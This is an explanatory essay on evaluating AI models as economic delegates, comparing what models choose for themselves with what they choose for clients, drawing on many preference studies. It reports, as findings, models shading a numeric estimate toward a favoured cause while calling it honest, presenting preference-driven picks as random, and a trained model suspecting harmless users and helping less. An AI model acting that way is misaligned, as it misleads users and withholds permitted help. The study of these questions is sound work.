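Since training and prompts both shape preferences, "the model would pay $900 for this laptop" is an incomplete claim. It has to specify at least three things:

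- the version of the model, because a few hundred new training examples can change its choices
- the full prompt, because a single line can reverse which company's product the model favours
- the persona that actually appears, because the prompt doesn't fully determine it

The third is easy to forget, but nobody had asked the Project Deal agent to become a human with a new chair.

This applies to ordinary delegates as well as evil ones. A retailer might write, "You are Max, a friendly shopping expert who loves a bargain." That is a persona prompt, even if the retailer thinks of it as branding. If an evaluator compares what the model buys for itself without this prompt with what Max buys for Maria, the chooser differs as well as the recipient. If Max pays $40 less for the same laptop, the bargain-loving persona may be the whole reason.

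The obvious defence of the self-choice baseline is to accept that preferences change with the persona and fix the chooser. The Assistant persona, under a fixed prompt and in a fixed version of the model, is a definite thing to measure. People use the Assistant rather than Damien Kross to buy a laptop, so it hardly matters which one he would have chosen. And if preferences belong to simulated characters rather than to the model behind them, the Assistant is still the right place to look for them.

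Some evidence supports this defence. Gilg and colleagues added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" to Gemma and measured its utilities again on 200 tasks. The new utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured without any prompt. So the default character remains stable under a small change of wording, and an evaluator can hope to find the same one in a later test.

The defence seems right about what an evaluator should measure, but it makes the results much less general. Businesses give the Assistant they deploy a name, a tone and rules about what to recommend, and customers add details of their own. An evaluator can infer little about Max from a baseline for the Assistant under one prompt, and so would need a new baseline for each delegate and another whenever the retailer edits the prompt.

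The words "for yourself" can also bring out a different character even when the system prompt is fixed. The evaluator could test for this by having the model rank the same set of unrelated tasks after each request. The character has probably stayed the same if the two rankings correlate at about 0.97, and has probably changed if they correlate at 0.4, which is within the range of correlations between the Assistant and Gemma's other personas. The evaluator would need to choose the tasks carefully, because almost any polite character would give similar rankings to a list full of requests for help with bribery.

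A harder problem is that even if the Assistant is a definite chooser, it may have no definite preference between laptops. In Gemma, its favourite tasks included writing a comic story, and its least favourite included faking customer videos. These are preferences about what work to do for other people, as we would expect from a character whose whole role is to help.

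## Stated preferences, performed choices and incentives

Suppose the Assistant has a preference between two laptops and says it would rather have the light one than the one with the large screen. An evaluator can test this answer in three increasingly demanding ways. She can ask about the laptops again in a more concrete setting and see whether the answers match. She can have the model choose and then carry out its choice. Or she can promise it the light laptop for good work and see whether the work improves.

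People often pass one of these tests and fail another. A man may say he loves opera, and choose it over a football match when a friend offers him a free ticket to either, but never work an extra shift to pay for a seat. All three facts are evidence of his tastes, but only the last indicates how hard he would bargain with a ticket seller.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared chatbots' answers to 23 questions about general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. They treated the answers as stated preferences and the choices as revealed preferences. One question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a matching scenario, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. Another version puts two people in the car's new path.

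They worded each general question in ten ways and counted how often the model endorsed a given principle. They then counted how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The deviation is the difference between the two shares:

D = |P(principle, in the scenarios) − P(principle, in general)|

If a model answers in 9 of 10 wordings that the sacrifice is acceptable but swerves in only half of the scenarios, its deviation (D) is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, meaning it always chose one principle when asked in general and always chose the other in the scenarios.

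Not every deviation is a contradiction. The general question about sacrifice asks what is acceptable, while the scenario asks what the car should do, and someone can consistently think that swerving is allowed but not required. Another general question asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. Its scenario casts the model as Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. The general question is about other people's behaviour, so Peter can differ from them without contradicting the model's answer. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, also objects to casting the model as a person like this. Since a persona prompt can change a model's preferences, Peter's choice may be weak evidence of what the Assistant would choose.

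Wang and colleagues object, more basically, that the scenarios are still hypothetical, and the model has no reason to think the events in them will happen. Both of the answers that Gu and colleagues compare are therefore stated preferences, one general and one specific. The results from Gu and colleagues still give an evaluator a reason to ask about particular laptops at particular prices, because a model that says it values quality over price may not choose that way between two particular laptops.

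### When a model may answer "it depends"

How well a model's general and specific answers match also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. For one ranking, they asked the model directly which of two values it prioritized. For the other, they had it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and inferred which values it had prioritized. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

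When models had to pick a side in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

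Both changes have the same cause. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and with the direct questions this removed pairs on which the model had no firm preference. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. The values still being compared were ones between which the model had expressed a preference, so they unsurprisingly predicted its choices better.

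In the dilemmas, however, some models gave hardly any definite answers. A model that is neutral in 99% of 3,000 dilemmas makes only 30 choices, so chance will decide much of the resulting ranking of 16 values. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Evaluators therefore can't rely on this kind of prompt to make a model's choices match its stated values.

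She should at least give the model a way to express indifference, since a forced choice can produce a tidy ranking even from a model with no preference. An answer of "depends" is more useful if she asks what it depends on. If the model replies that it depends on what the user needs the laptop for, it is still choosing for the user, and her question hasn't shown what it would choose for itself.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

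Wang and colleagues get closer to real choices by making models do the tasks they pick. They ran three experiments on each of 20 models. In the first, the model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing joke meanings for acronyms.

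Models might prefer short tasks only because they are short, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that required about the same amount of writing. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, and that trend was stronger among the nine models that always reason before answering than among the nine that answered without reasoning.

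In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, in categories such as factual queries, relationship advice and product recommendations. Wang and colleagues added 20 "leisure" questions. To make them, they let models write about any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that could have prompted such pieces. One was about what makes fungi so special.

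Nearly every model picked the leisure questions most, often by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, where the difference between two categories' scores gives the chance that a model picks one over the other. The gap between a model's top-scoring and lowest-scoring categories was typically over 600 points, so it would pick the top one over the lowest about 97% of the time.

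"Leisure" may be too strong a word here. When models wrote freely, 84% of their essays were contemplative in tone, and memory was the most common subject. A model may choose a question about memory because it leads to the kind of text the model would produce anyway. Authorship could also affect the comparison, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues asked for casual, messy wording to make the leisure questions sound human, but they might still be unusually easy for other models to answer.

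#### The jobs models choose last

The third experiment used 180 work assignments from nine industries. The model chose between two of them and began the one it preferred. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, and retail and finance also scored below average. In the Quora experiment, all 20 models strongly avoided requests to recommend a product or service.

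So the models tended to avoid much of the work that people want delegates to do. Buying Maria a laptop, for example, combines a product recommendation with a retail transaction. Models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and a good delegate sometimes has to tell a client that she can't afford what she wants.

If this dislike made a model careless, it would probably be careless when shopping for itself too, and the self-choice comparison would not reveal the problem, as happened with the Canadian advisers. But the experiment measured only which tasks models choose, and they may do equally well on the tasks they avoid. Wang and colleagues also caution that their labels may not capture what drives the choices. A model that avoids real estate tasks may dislike some other feature those tasks share, not real estate itself.

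A forced choice also can't show whether a model would rather do nothing than take its least favourite job. Anthropic has published some evidence on this in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. A forum post called *do llms have stable preferences* explains that the card for Claude 4 used Elo scores and set the score for opting out at zero. Claude therefore tends to turn down tasks with negative scores when it can. According to Wang and colleagues, that card and those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover preferences on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These dimensions wouldn't show which of two laptops Claude prefers, but an evaluator could borrow the zero point to check whether Claude would rather opt out than receive either.

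#### Is doing the task a real stake?

Economists often pay people according to their choices, so a careless or insincere answer costs them money. Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task serves the same purpose for a model. In the third experiment, they cut off the work after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

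A person who picks the wrong task loses an afternoon and may be bored throughout it. A model doesn't get tired or give up other plans to do the task, and we don't know whether sorting 160 words is bad for it in any way. On the thin view of preference, this doesn't matter much, because the model's choice decides what it does next and the pattern of choices is stable. That makes the task a consequence of the choice, but calling it a stake assumes that the model has something to gain or lose.

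A useful test would offer a model the same pairs of tasks with and without requiring it to do the one it picks. If its choices changed, that would be good evidence that the model takes the work into account. Wang and colleagues' three experiments can't show how much difference this requirement made, because the model had to start the work in all of them.

We can learn quite a lot from performed choices about which work a model prefers, but much less about which goods it prefers. A model that chooses to write crossword clues then has to write them. When a model chooses a laptop, the choice has no later effect on it, even if it places a real order with real money. A human buyer has to live with a bad screen for years.

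### Working for a preferred outcome

If a preference motivates a model, offering it what it prefers should change how it works. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having seven models write for imaginary competitions. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own fitted ranking. For example, a model might write one essay to have 1,000 people saved from a terminal illness and another on the same topic to have one person saved.

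The writing tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair of entries. They saw the task and the two texts but not the promised outcomes, so they couldn't favour an entry because of its promised outcome. They judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and a majority vote decided the result.

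The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs. In those pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), compared with the 50% expected if the outcomes had no effect. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and type of writing. The win rate leaves out more than half of the pairs, but the many ties also suggest that the promised outcome made little difference.

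This null result could mean that the judges can't recognise better writing, or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran several other comparisons with the same kinds of writing and the same judging method.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
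| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Children's hospital, no plea | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The plea for effort is the most informative control. Both prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, but one added that the competition mattered and the model had to do its best. Text written with this plea won more than three quarters of the decided pairs, so the models could write better than they did for the ordinary hospital prompt, and the judges could detect the difference. Yet the last row shows no improvement from a high-ranked outcome.

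The plea also made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than 2. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either, nor did a larger gap between the two outcomes' fitted utilities. Models solved 57.74% of a set of coding problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.46% with a low-ranked one and 57.32% with none.

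These results don't rule out a small effect. The top of the interval is 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the plea, so the outcomes could have had up to about an eighth of the plea's effect. A preference that weak would be of little use for predicting how hard a model works.

### What the missing effect means

The prizes were causes for a sponsor to fund, and none benefited the model, so the experiment tests whether models will work harder for the sake of others. Many people sincerely prefer saving 1,000 lives to saving one, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't run the experiment on people, so we don't know how much better people would translate a passage to save the 1,000. A model could also be indifferent to causes and still work for something it wanted for itself, though it isn't obvious what that would be.

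The models may also not have believed that a sponsor would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness if a short essay won a competition, because the offer sounds like part of an experiment. Even a very generous person wouldn't put much effort into winning a prize she thought was imaginary.

The harmful causes provide some evidence against this explanation. Entries written for them lost to entries written for no cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so the models weren't ignoring the prompt's mention of funding. But a model could respond to a harmful cause without believing the claim about funding. Someone who gets an email asking her to help fund a terrorist group will probably refuse even if she is fairly sure it's a hoax, but she will ignore an email promising a fortune to charity in return for an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also chose causes that developers had probably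 trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a weaker form of refusal.

The plea for effort also needs careful interpretation, because it shows that a model can write better when told to, not that it wants the prize. Maria's instruction to "bargain hard" might change a delegate's work a lot, even if who gets the laptop barely affects it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can rank outcomes coherently without having a reason to work for them. It's much weaker evidence that models have no motivating preferences. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that such preferences could appear in other settings or for other outcomes, and they didn't test the most advanced models available.

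### Advice follows preferences more closely than effort

A model's preferences can affect its users without changing how hard it works. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured five leading models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings based on the models' preferences and on their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

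The match between preferences and advice is less impressive than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to offer their own opinion. But people do ask for advice this way. If Maria asks which laptop to buy and the model answers according to its own ranking, the advice reflects its preferences instead of her needs.

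Slama and colleagues found that preferences were much less related to performance. They gave models a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, and told them that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and the other two showed no clear relationship. For one of the two that did better, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

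Slama and colleagues also tried harder tasks in which the models could use tools, including some computer security challenges, and found no effect. This is weak evidence against a small effect, because they tested only ten recipients per model with five attempts at each task, too few to detect a small difference. They suggest two explanations for the weak results. Training to be helpful may lead a model to do well no matter who benefits, or the preferences may be shallow associations that affect its answers to direct questions but little else.

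In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman didn't find this kind of effect. The experiment is only a small part of the paper, so it shouldn't outweigh thousands of judged pairs, but it suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

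Another experiment by Betley and colleagues may explain why. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They also told the models that the user had a bet with a friend, and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

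The model can secure the outcome in the giraffe task by writing a smaller number, whereas in the writing competition it has to produce a better essay and the judges have to recognize that it is better. A preference may be strong enough to change an answer but too weak to improve a long piece of work. The giraffe task also differs in setting a good cause against a bad one. Harmful causes had an effect in the writing competition too, so the models may have been avoiding the bad cause more than pursuing the good one.

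Preferences can also affect choices a model makes for somebody else. Betley and colleagues asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then told them to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they liked, but mostly presented their picks as random. If a delegate does the same when choosing a laptop for Maria, she may never learn that its own preferences decided the choice.

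### Why bargaining needs more than a ranking

Bargaining combines choices of both kinds. Accepting or rejecting an offer is like writing down a number, since a single word can settle the price. But getting a good price usually takes work, such as looking for other sellers, finding an argument for a discount and asking again after a refusal. A model could firmly prefer a lower price and still accept a poor offer, because the preference doesn't make it do that work.

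*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that preferences measured with simple questions poorly predict strategic behaviour. It compares preferences estimated from one-off choices with preferences inferred from how models played strategic games. The one-off choices implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the games did. An evaluator who relied on such questions might therefore expect a model to be generous to a seller but find that it bargains much harder. If she used that prediction as her self-choice baseline, she would wrongly conclude that the model was working harder for Maria than for itself.

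A researcher can avoid this mistake by watching the model bargain in both conditions, but she still needs some reason to think it tries harder when it stands to benefit. Levitt and Syverson's comparison relies on this, because an estate agent's effort on his own house shows what he can do when the reward is his. If a promised benefit doesn't affect how hard a model works, the price it gets for itself doesn't show what it can do.

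Suppose a model makes one counteroffer when buying a laptop for itself and pays $940. It makes the same counteroffer for Maria and also pays $940. If told to "bargain as hard as you can", it would have got either laptop for $880. The self-choice gap is zero, but Maria paid $60 more than she needed to, and an evaluator could find this out only by changing the instruction.

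## Experiments that change only who benefits

An evaluator can avoid the problem of effort by changing only who benefits from a choice. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $80 and a 50% chance of $200, once for itself and once for Maria. Neither choice involves haggling, and Maria's version adds no budget or deadline. If the model gambles for itself but takes the $80 for her, the change of beneficiary is the obvious explanation.

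Economists have long run experiments like this on people, partly to find out whether we are as careful with other people's money as with our own.

### Paying to choose for a stranger

In the usual design, a participant chooses between two payments for a stranger, and her own earnings are the same either way. She therefore has a reason to choose carefully only if she cares what the stranger gets. If she doesn't, she can pick either payment, and the researchers can't tell her answer from a considered one. In a 2009 experiment of this kind by Reynolds and colleagues, people took fewer risks for others than for themselves, but in a 2011 experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues, management students in India took more.

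In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) fix this by making the participant pay for what the stranger receives. They first use her own choices to find a sure payment and a gamble that she values equally for herself, such as a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $12. They then measure how much of her own money she would give up for the stranger to receive each one. If she would give up $2 for the sure payment but only $1.50 for the gamble, she is more cautious for the stranger than for herself, since she valued the two equally for herself. To measure patience, they replace the gamble with a larger payment that arrives later. They can also scale the stranger's payments up or down to make giving cheaper or more expensive.

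A selfish participant gives up nothing in either case, so the researchers can identify her instead of mistaking her answers for an opinion about risk. A significant fraction of the participants were selfish, roughly in line with the 25% in an earlier study.

Participants varied a lot, but most commonly they were more cautious and more impatient for the stranger than for themselves. Questions that cost nothing to answer understated how many people were more cautious for others. Selfishness doesn't fully explain this, because participants who cared about the stranger also answered differently when their answers cost them something. The costly answers were more consistent across tasks and better predicted a participant's answer to a question left out of the analysis.

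As the survey of physicians also suggested, people may choose differently for others even when they earn no commission.

It is hard to require the same sacrifice in an experiment on a language model, because the model would have to give up something it values, and whether it values anything for itself is what the evaluator wants to find out. Experiments on models therefore resemble the older design, in which participants give up nothing. A model with no stake in either outcome is in the same position as the selfish participant who can pick either payment, except that the evaluator can't identify it by asking a follow-up question about its own money.

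### One gamble, three beneficiaries

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to changing only who benefits. They gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The models chose for themselves in one version, for a person they represented in another, and for another AI they represented in a third. The gambles and sure amounts were the same in all three versions, and the tokens couldn't buy anything.

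The table gives each model's certainty equivalent in tokens. The gamble pays 10 on average, so a lower number means more caution.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
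| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models choose differently depending on who benefits, and all five are most cautious when a person does. When offered a sure 8 tokens, Claude Opus 5 usually gambles if the tokens are its own, but takes the sure amount about half the time if they are a person's. Kimi K3 shows the largest shift, about 1.8 tokens.

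Opus 5 is more cautious with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Kimi and Llama are less cautious with their own. GLM and Gemini treat the two alike. The other four models show no meaningful difference between any of the beneficiaries.

Most of these gaps are small. The sure amounts rise one token at a time, and only Opus 5, Kimi and GLM shift by more than one step between choosing for themselves and choosing for a person. Gemini's shift of 0.4 tokens means only that it sometimes accepts a sure 9 tokens for a person but not for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared Opus 5's token choices with its choices on gambles that mentioned no beneficiary. None of the token results was far enough from the results on those gambles to count as an effect of context, although the results for itself and for a person clearly differ.

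One model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request to choose for itself, even though nothing depended on the tokens. It refused 69% of the requests to choose for a person and refused least often when choosing for another AI. A safety filter returned the refusals without giving a reason, so they may show little about the model's own dispositions. Even so, an evaluator would have no self-choices to use as a baseline for Opus 5.5, though she could still collect some of its choices for clients.

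### When the tokens buy something

A model might be indifferent to worthless tokens and still care about something they could buy. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a sentence or two explaining what the final number of tokens would determine. If the recipient was the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more GPU cores (processors to help it complete future tasks) or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. If the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10. The researchers wanted to see whether the description alone changed the choices, and weren't trying to convince the models that anyone would deliver the rewards.

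When adding a consequence reliably changed the models' choices, it usually made them more cautious. Of 42 valid comparisons between choices with and without a consequence, holding the beneficiary fixed, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol shifted in at least one comparison. Steering had a larger effect than GPU cores wherever the two effects could be told apart.

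The next table shows how this changes the difference between self and client. The figures for GPU cores, steering and money are approximate because they come from adding the reported shifts to the certainty equivalents without consequences.

| Model | Itself: no use | Itself: GPU cores | Itself: steering | Person: no use | Person: money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
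| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With worthless tokens, Opus 5 is 1.1 tokens more cautious for a person than for itself. The gap shrinks to about 0.2 when its own tokens can be exchanged for steering and the person's for money. Gemini's gap grows from 0.4 to about 1.1, because its choices change when a person can receive money but not when it is offered either reward itself. Ranking the two models by the size of this gap would therefore give one order with worthless tokens and the opposite order with these rewards.

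It isn't obvious which version is fairer. An evaluator who wants both rewards to matter has to make them different, because $10 is useless to a model and steering is useless to a person. She then can't tell how much of the gap comes from who benefits and how much comes from the reward.

The extra caution doesn't show that the models want GPU cores for themselves either. A completely selfless assistant would have reason to protect both GPU cores and steering strength, because more cores would help it complete tasks for its users and stronger steering would make it more helpful to them. The models might also be more cautious just because the prompt sounds more serious once the tokens have a consequence. In separate tests of wording, Mikaelson and colleagues include the sentence "Tokens convert to compute credits for you" among changes that shouldn't affect a genuine risk preference. That makes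 it awkward to treat such a sentence as a real stake in another experiment.

### A gap may be a guess about the beneficiary

The beneficiary experiment also changed the model's task. When the model chose for a person or another AI, the prompt included an instruction to estimate what that person or AI would prefer, whereas when it chose for itself, it only had to say which option it wanted. A model could respond differently to these two tasks even if it cared equally about itself and the other party.

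Mikaelson and colleagues also interpret their results this way. People tend to dislike risk, so a model that takes their preferences into account should choose more cautiously for a person. On this reading, Opus 5's certainty equivalent of 7.98 is its estimate of an ordinary person's attitude to the gamble, and the difference of 1.1 tokens should be classified under tastes when accounting for agency costs.

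Whether the estimate serves the client depends on the client's finances and attitude to risk. Suppose Opus 5 represents Maria and accepts a sure $80 for her instead of an even chance of $200 or nothing. If Maria has rent due on Friday, she may well be grateful. If she has plenty of savings and doesn't mind risk, the choice costs her $20 on average. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the gap between what it does for her and what it does for itself is also the same, but the agency cost is zero in the first case and $20 in the second.

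A model that chooses differently for Maria than for itself may have wrongly guessed that she wants what most people want, which isn't disloyalty in the ordinary sense. The evaluator could test this by telling the model that Maria has said she cares only about the average payout. If its certainty equivalent for her then rises to about the same level as for itself, the gap probably came from a wrong guess. If it still takes the sure $80, the model is ignoring what she wants, perhaps because it thinks nobody should gamble with a client's money.

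Information about beneficiaries can affect people's choices too. In a 2012 experiment described by Agranov and colleagues, Harrison and colleagues found no significant difference between people's individual choices and their votes on a gamble for a group. But when participants learned how risk-averse the other members were, they became more cautious in the group vote. This gap appeared because participants knew more about the beneficiaries, and nothing suggests that they cared less about them.

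The evaluator could also give both prompts the same form. She could ask the model to choose for Maria without first estimating her preferences, or ask it to estimate its own preferences before choosing for itself. If the gap then disappears, the difference in form caused it.

#### Is the model guessing about itself too?

The self-choice may also be a guess. A model with no attitude of its own towards tokens could respond to "for yourself" by working out what an AI would choose. Its choices for itself should then match its choices for another AI, and they roughly do for GLM, Gemini and the four models that ignore the beneficiary.

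For Opus 5, Kimi and Llama, the two differ by about 0.4 to 0.6 tokens. This is some evidence that these models treat "you" as more than "an AI". But the differences are smaller than one step on the scale of sure amounts, and they are not all in the same direction. This comparison also has the same flaw as the comparison with a person, because the model had to estimate the other AI's preferences but not its own.

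Another part of the same paper suggests what a model may do when this kind of information is missing. On bare gambles, which named no beneficiary, Llama 4 Maverick treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified in its written reasoning, then adopted a default that was sometimes cautious and sometimes neutral, depending on the stakes. When a scenario supplied a decision maker and a purpose, the model mostly chose close to expected value. If its written reasoning reflects how it chose, Llama wasn't relying on an attitude of its own on the bare gambles.

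### No gap has several explanations too

GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent is 9.50 whether the tokens go to itself, a person or another AI, and it is the same when the tokens stand for GPU cores, steering or money. The model gets a perfect score on a self-choice comparison because it makes the same choices with Maria's tokens as with its own.

A model that makes the same choices whoever benefits may be perfectly loyal, or it may have no interest in its own tokens. In the second case, there is no self-interested conduct to compare with its work for Maria. Mikaelson and colleagues take this insensitivity in several models as a sign that the models are committed to maximising expected value, which doesn't depend on who benefits.

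The prompt asked for an estimate of the person's preferences, so a figure of 9.50 for a person may even be a poor result. Suppose Maria is the sort of person who would swap the gamble for a sure 8 tokens. A loyal agent with her tastes would have a certainty equivalent of 8, whatever it did for itself. With the symbols used earlier for the agent's own choice (S), its choice for the client (C) and the choices of the two loyal agents (T and L), we have S = C = 9.5 and T = L = 8, so

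S − C = (L − C) + (S − T) + (T − L) = −1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 0

The model misjudges what Maria wants by 1.5 tokens, but its own tastes differ from hers by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two differences cancel. The minus sign doesn't mean that the model did better than a loyal agent, because a higher certainty equivalent, unlike a higher sale price, is better only for a client who likes risk. A model that moved to 8 for Maria would have served her well, but the self-choice comparison would make it look like the worse agent because it would show a gap of 1.5.

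None of the nine models could gain by serving a person badly, because its own tokens stayed the same whatever it chose for the person. Even a completely selfish model could therefore choose faithfully for Maria. A token experiment with a conflict of interest like the estate agent's would let the model keep something that the person loses.

### Models that share their own money

The dictator game sets the model's payoff against someone else's. One player divides a sum of money between itself and another player, who has to accept the division. A player who cares only about its own payoff keeps everything.

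In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had a range of open models play this game. Most had 7 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them much smaller than the leading systems. Most of the models favoured a nearly equal split.

To describe such choices, Cook and colleagues use a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If the chooser gets x and the other player gets y, the chooser's utility is

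U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the chooser minds having less than the other player, and β how much it minds having more. If a chooser with a β of 0.6 divides $10, keeping all of it gives a utility of 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, keeping $7 gives 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6, and an equal split gives 5. In this simple version, the best choice is to split equally if β is above 0.5 and to keep everything if it is below 0.5. Cook and colleagues estimate stronger inequality aversion in the models than is typical of people in similar experiments.

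This generosity depended on framing. When the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources, the models kept more for themselves. Moving from the first person to the third also changed their choices. In their written reasoning, the models often recognised the games from the economics literature, so an equal split may partly reflect what they had read about such experiments. Training also rewards answers that people find fair and agreeable, and Cook and colleagues warn that a model may accept a worse payoff to give such an answer.

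If a model gives away some of its own payoff, its choices for itself are a poor baseline for judging how well it serves a client. Suppose a model is selling a used laptop. The owner would accept $600, and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. When the laptop is its own, the model splits the difference and sells for $800. When the laptop is Maria's, the model bargains harder because its job is to help her, and it gets $850. It seems to serve her $50 better than it serves itself. But if a loyal agent with the same skill would have got $920, Maria has lost $70, and the comparison with the model's own sale doesn't show that loss.

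The wording of the self-choice prompt could then reverse the verdict. If the evaluator describes the model's own sale as a routine exchange, without hinting that anything is being divided, the model may hold out for $900. Its $850 for Maria would then look like shortchanging her by $50, even though nothing about her sale has changed.

The price an estate agent gets for his own house is roughly the best he can do. If a model is more generous with its own money than with its client's, the price it gets when selling for itself shows only what it is willing to accept, which may be less than the best it can do.

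### Tasks for the user, a third party or the model

Models may also favor some beneficiaries over others when they choose tasks. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* using Wang and colleagues' forced choice between tasks, with the tasks framed as benefiting the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody.

They mainly wanted to know whether training could change these preferences. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 12,000 invented documents each, such as news articles, research papers and policy briefs. All the documents described people using AI assistants for the same kinds of task, but each set gave a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of one's own, or just getting the task done. For example, a document about a researcher using an assistant to survey a field might say that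 she wanted to share the findings with the public, or that she wanted to hide inconvenient evidence from her funders.

The original model clearly preferred tasks that benefited the user to tasks that benefited a third party, with a score of 1.57, where zero means no preference. The score fell to 0.15 in the copy given text about exploitative users. Of all the versions, this copy also had the weakest overall preference for helping the user over other beneficiaries. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second model, OLMo, the pattern appeared to some degree but was less clear.

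The training documents were about users, so the model had learned to think badly of the people it works for. Its behaviour towards them also changed in other ways. It attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. It also helped less fully with harmless requests, averaging 0.79 on a scale of how fully a model helps, compared with 0.87 for the original model.

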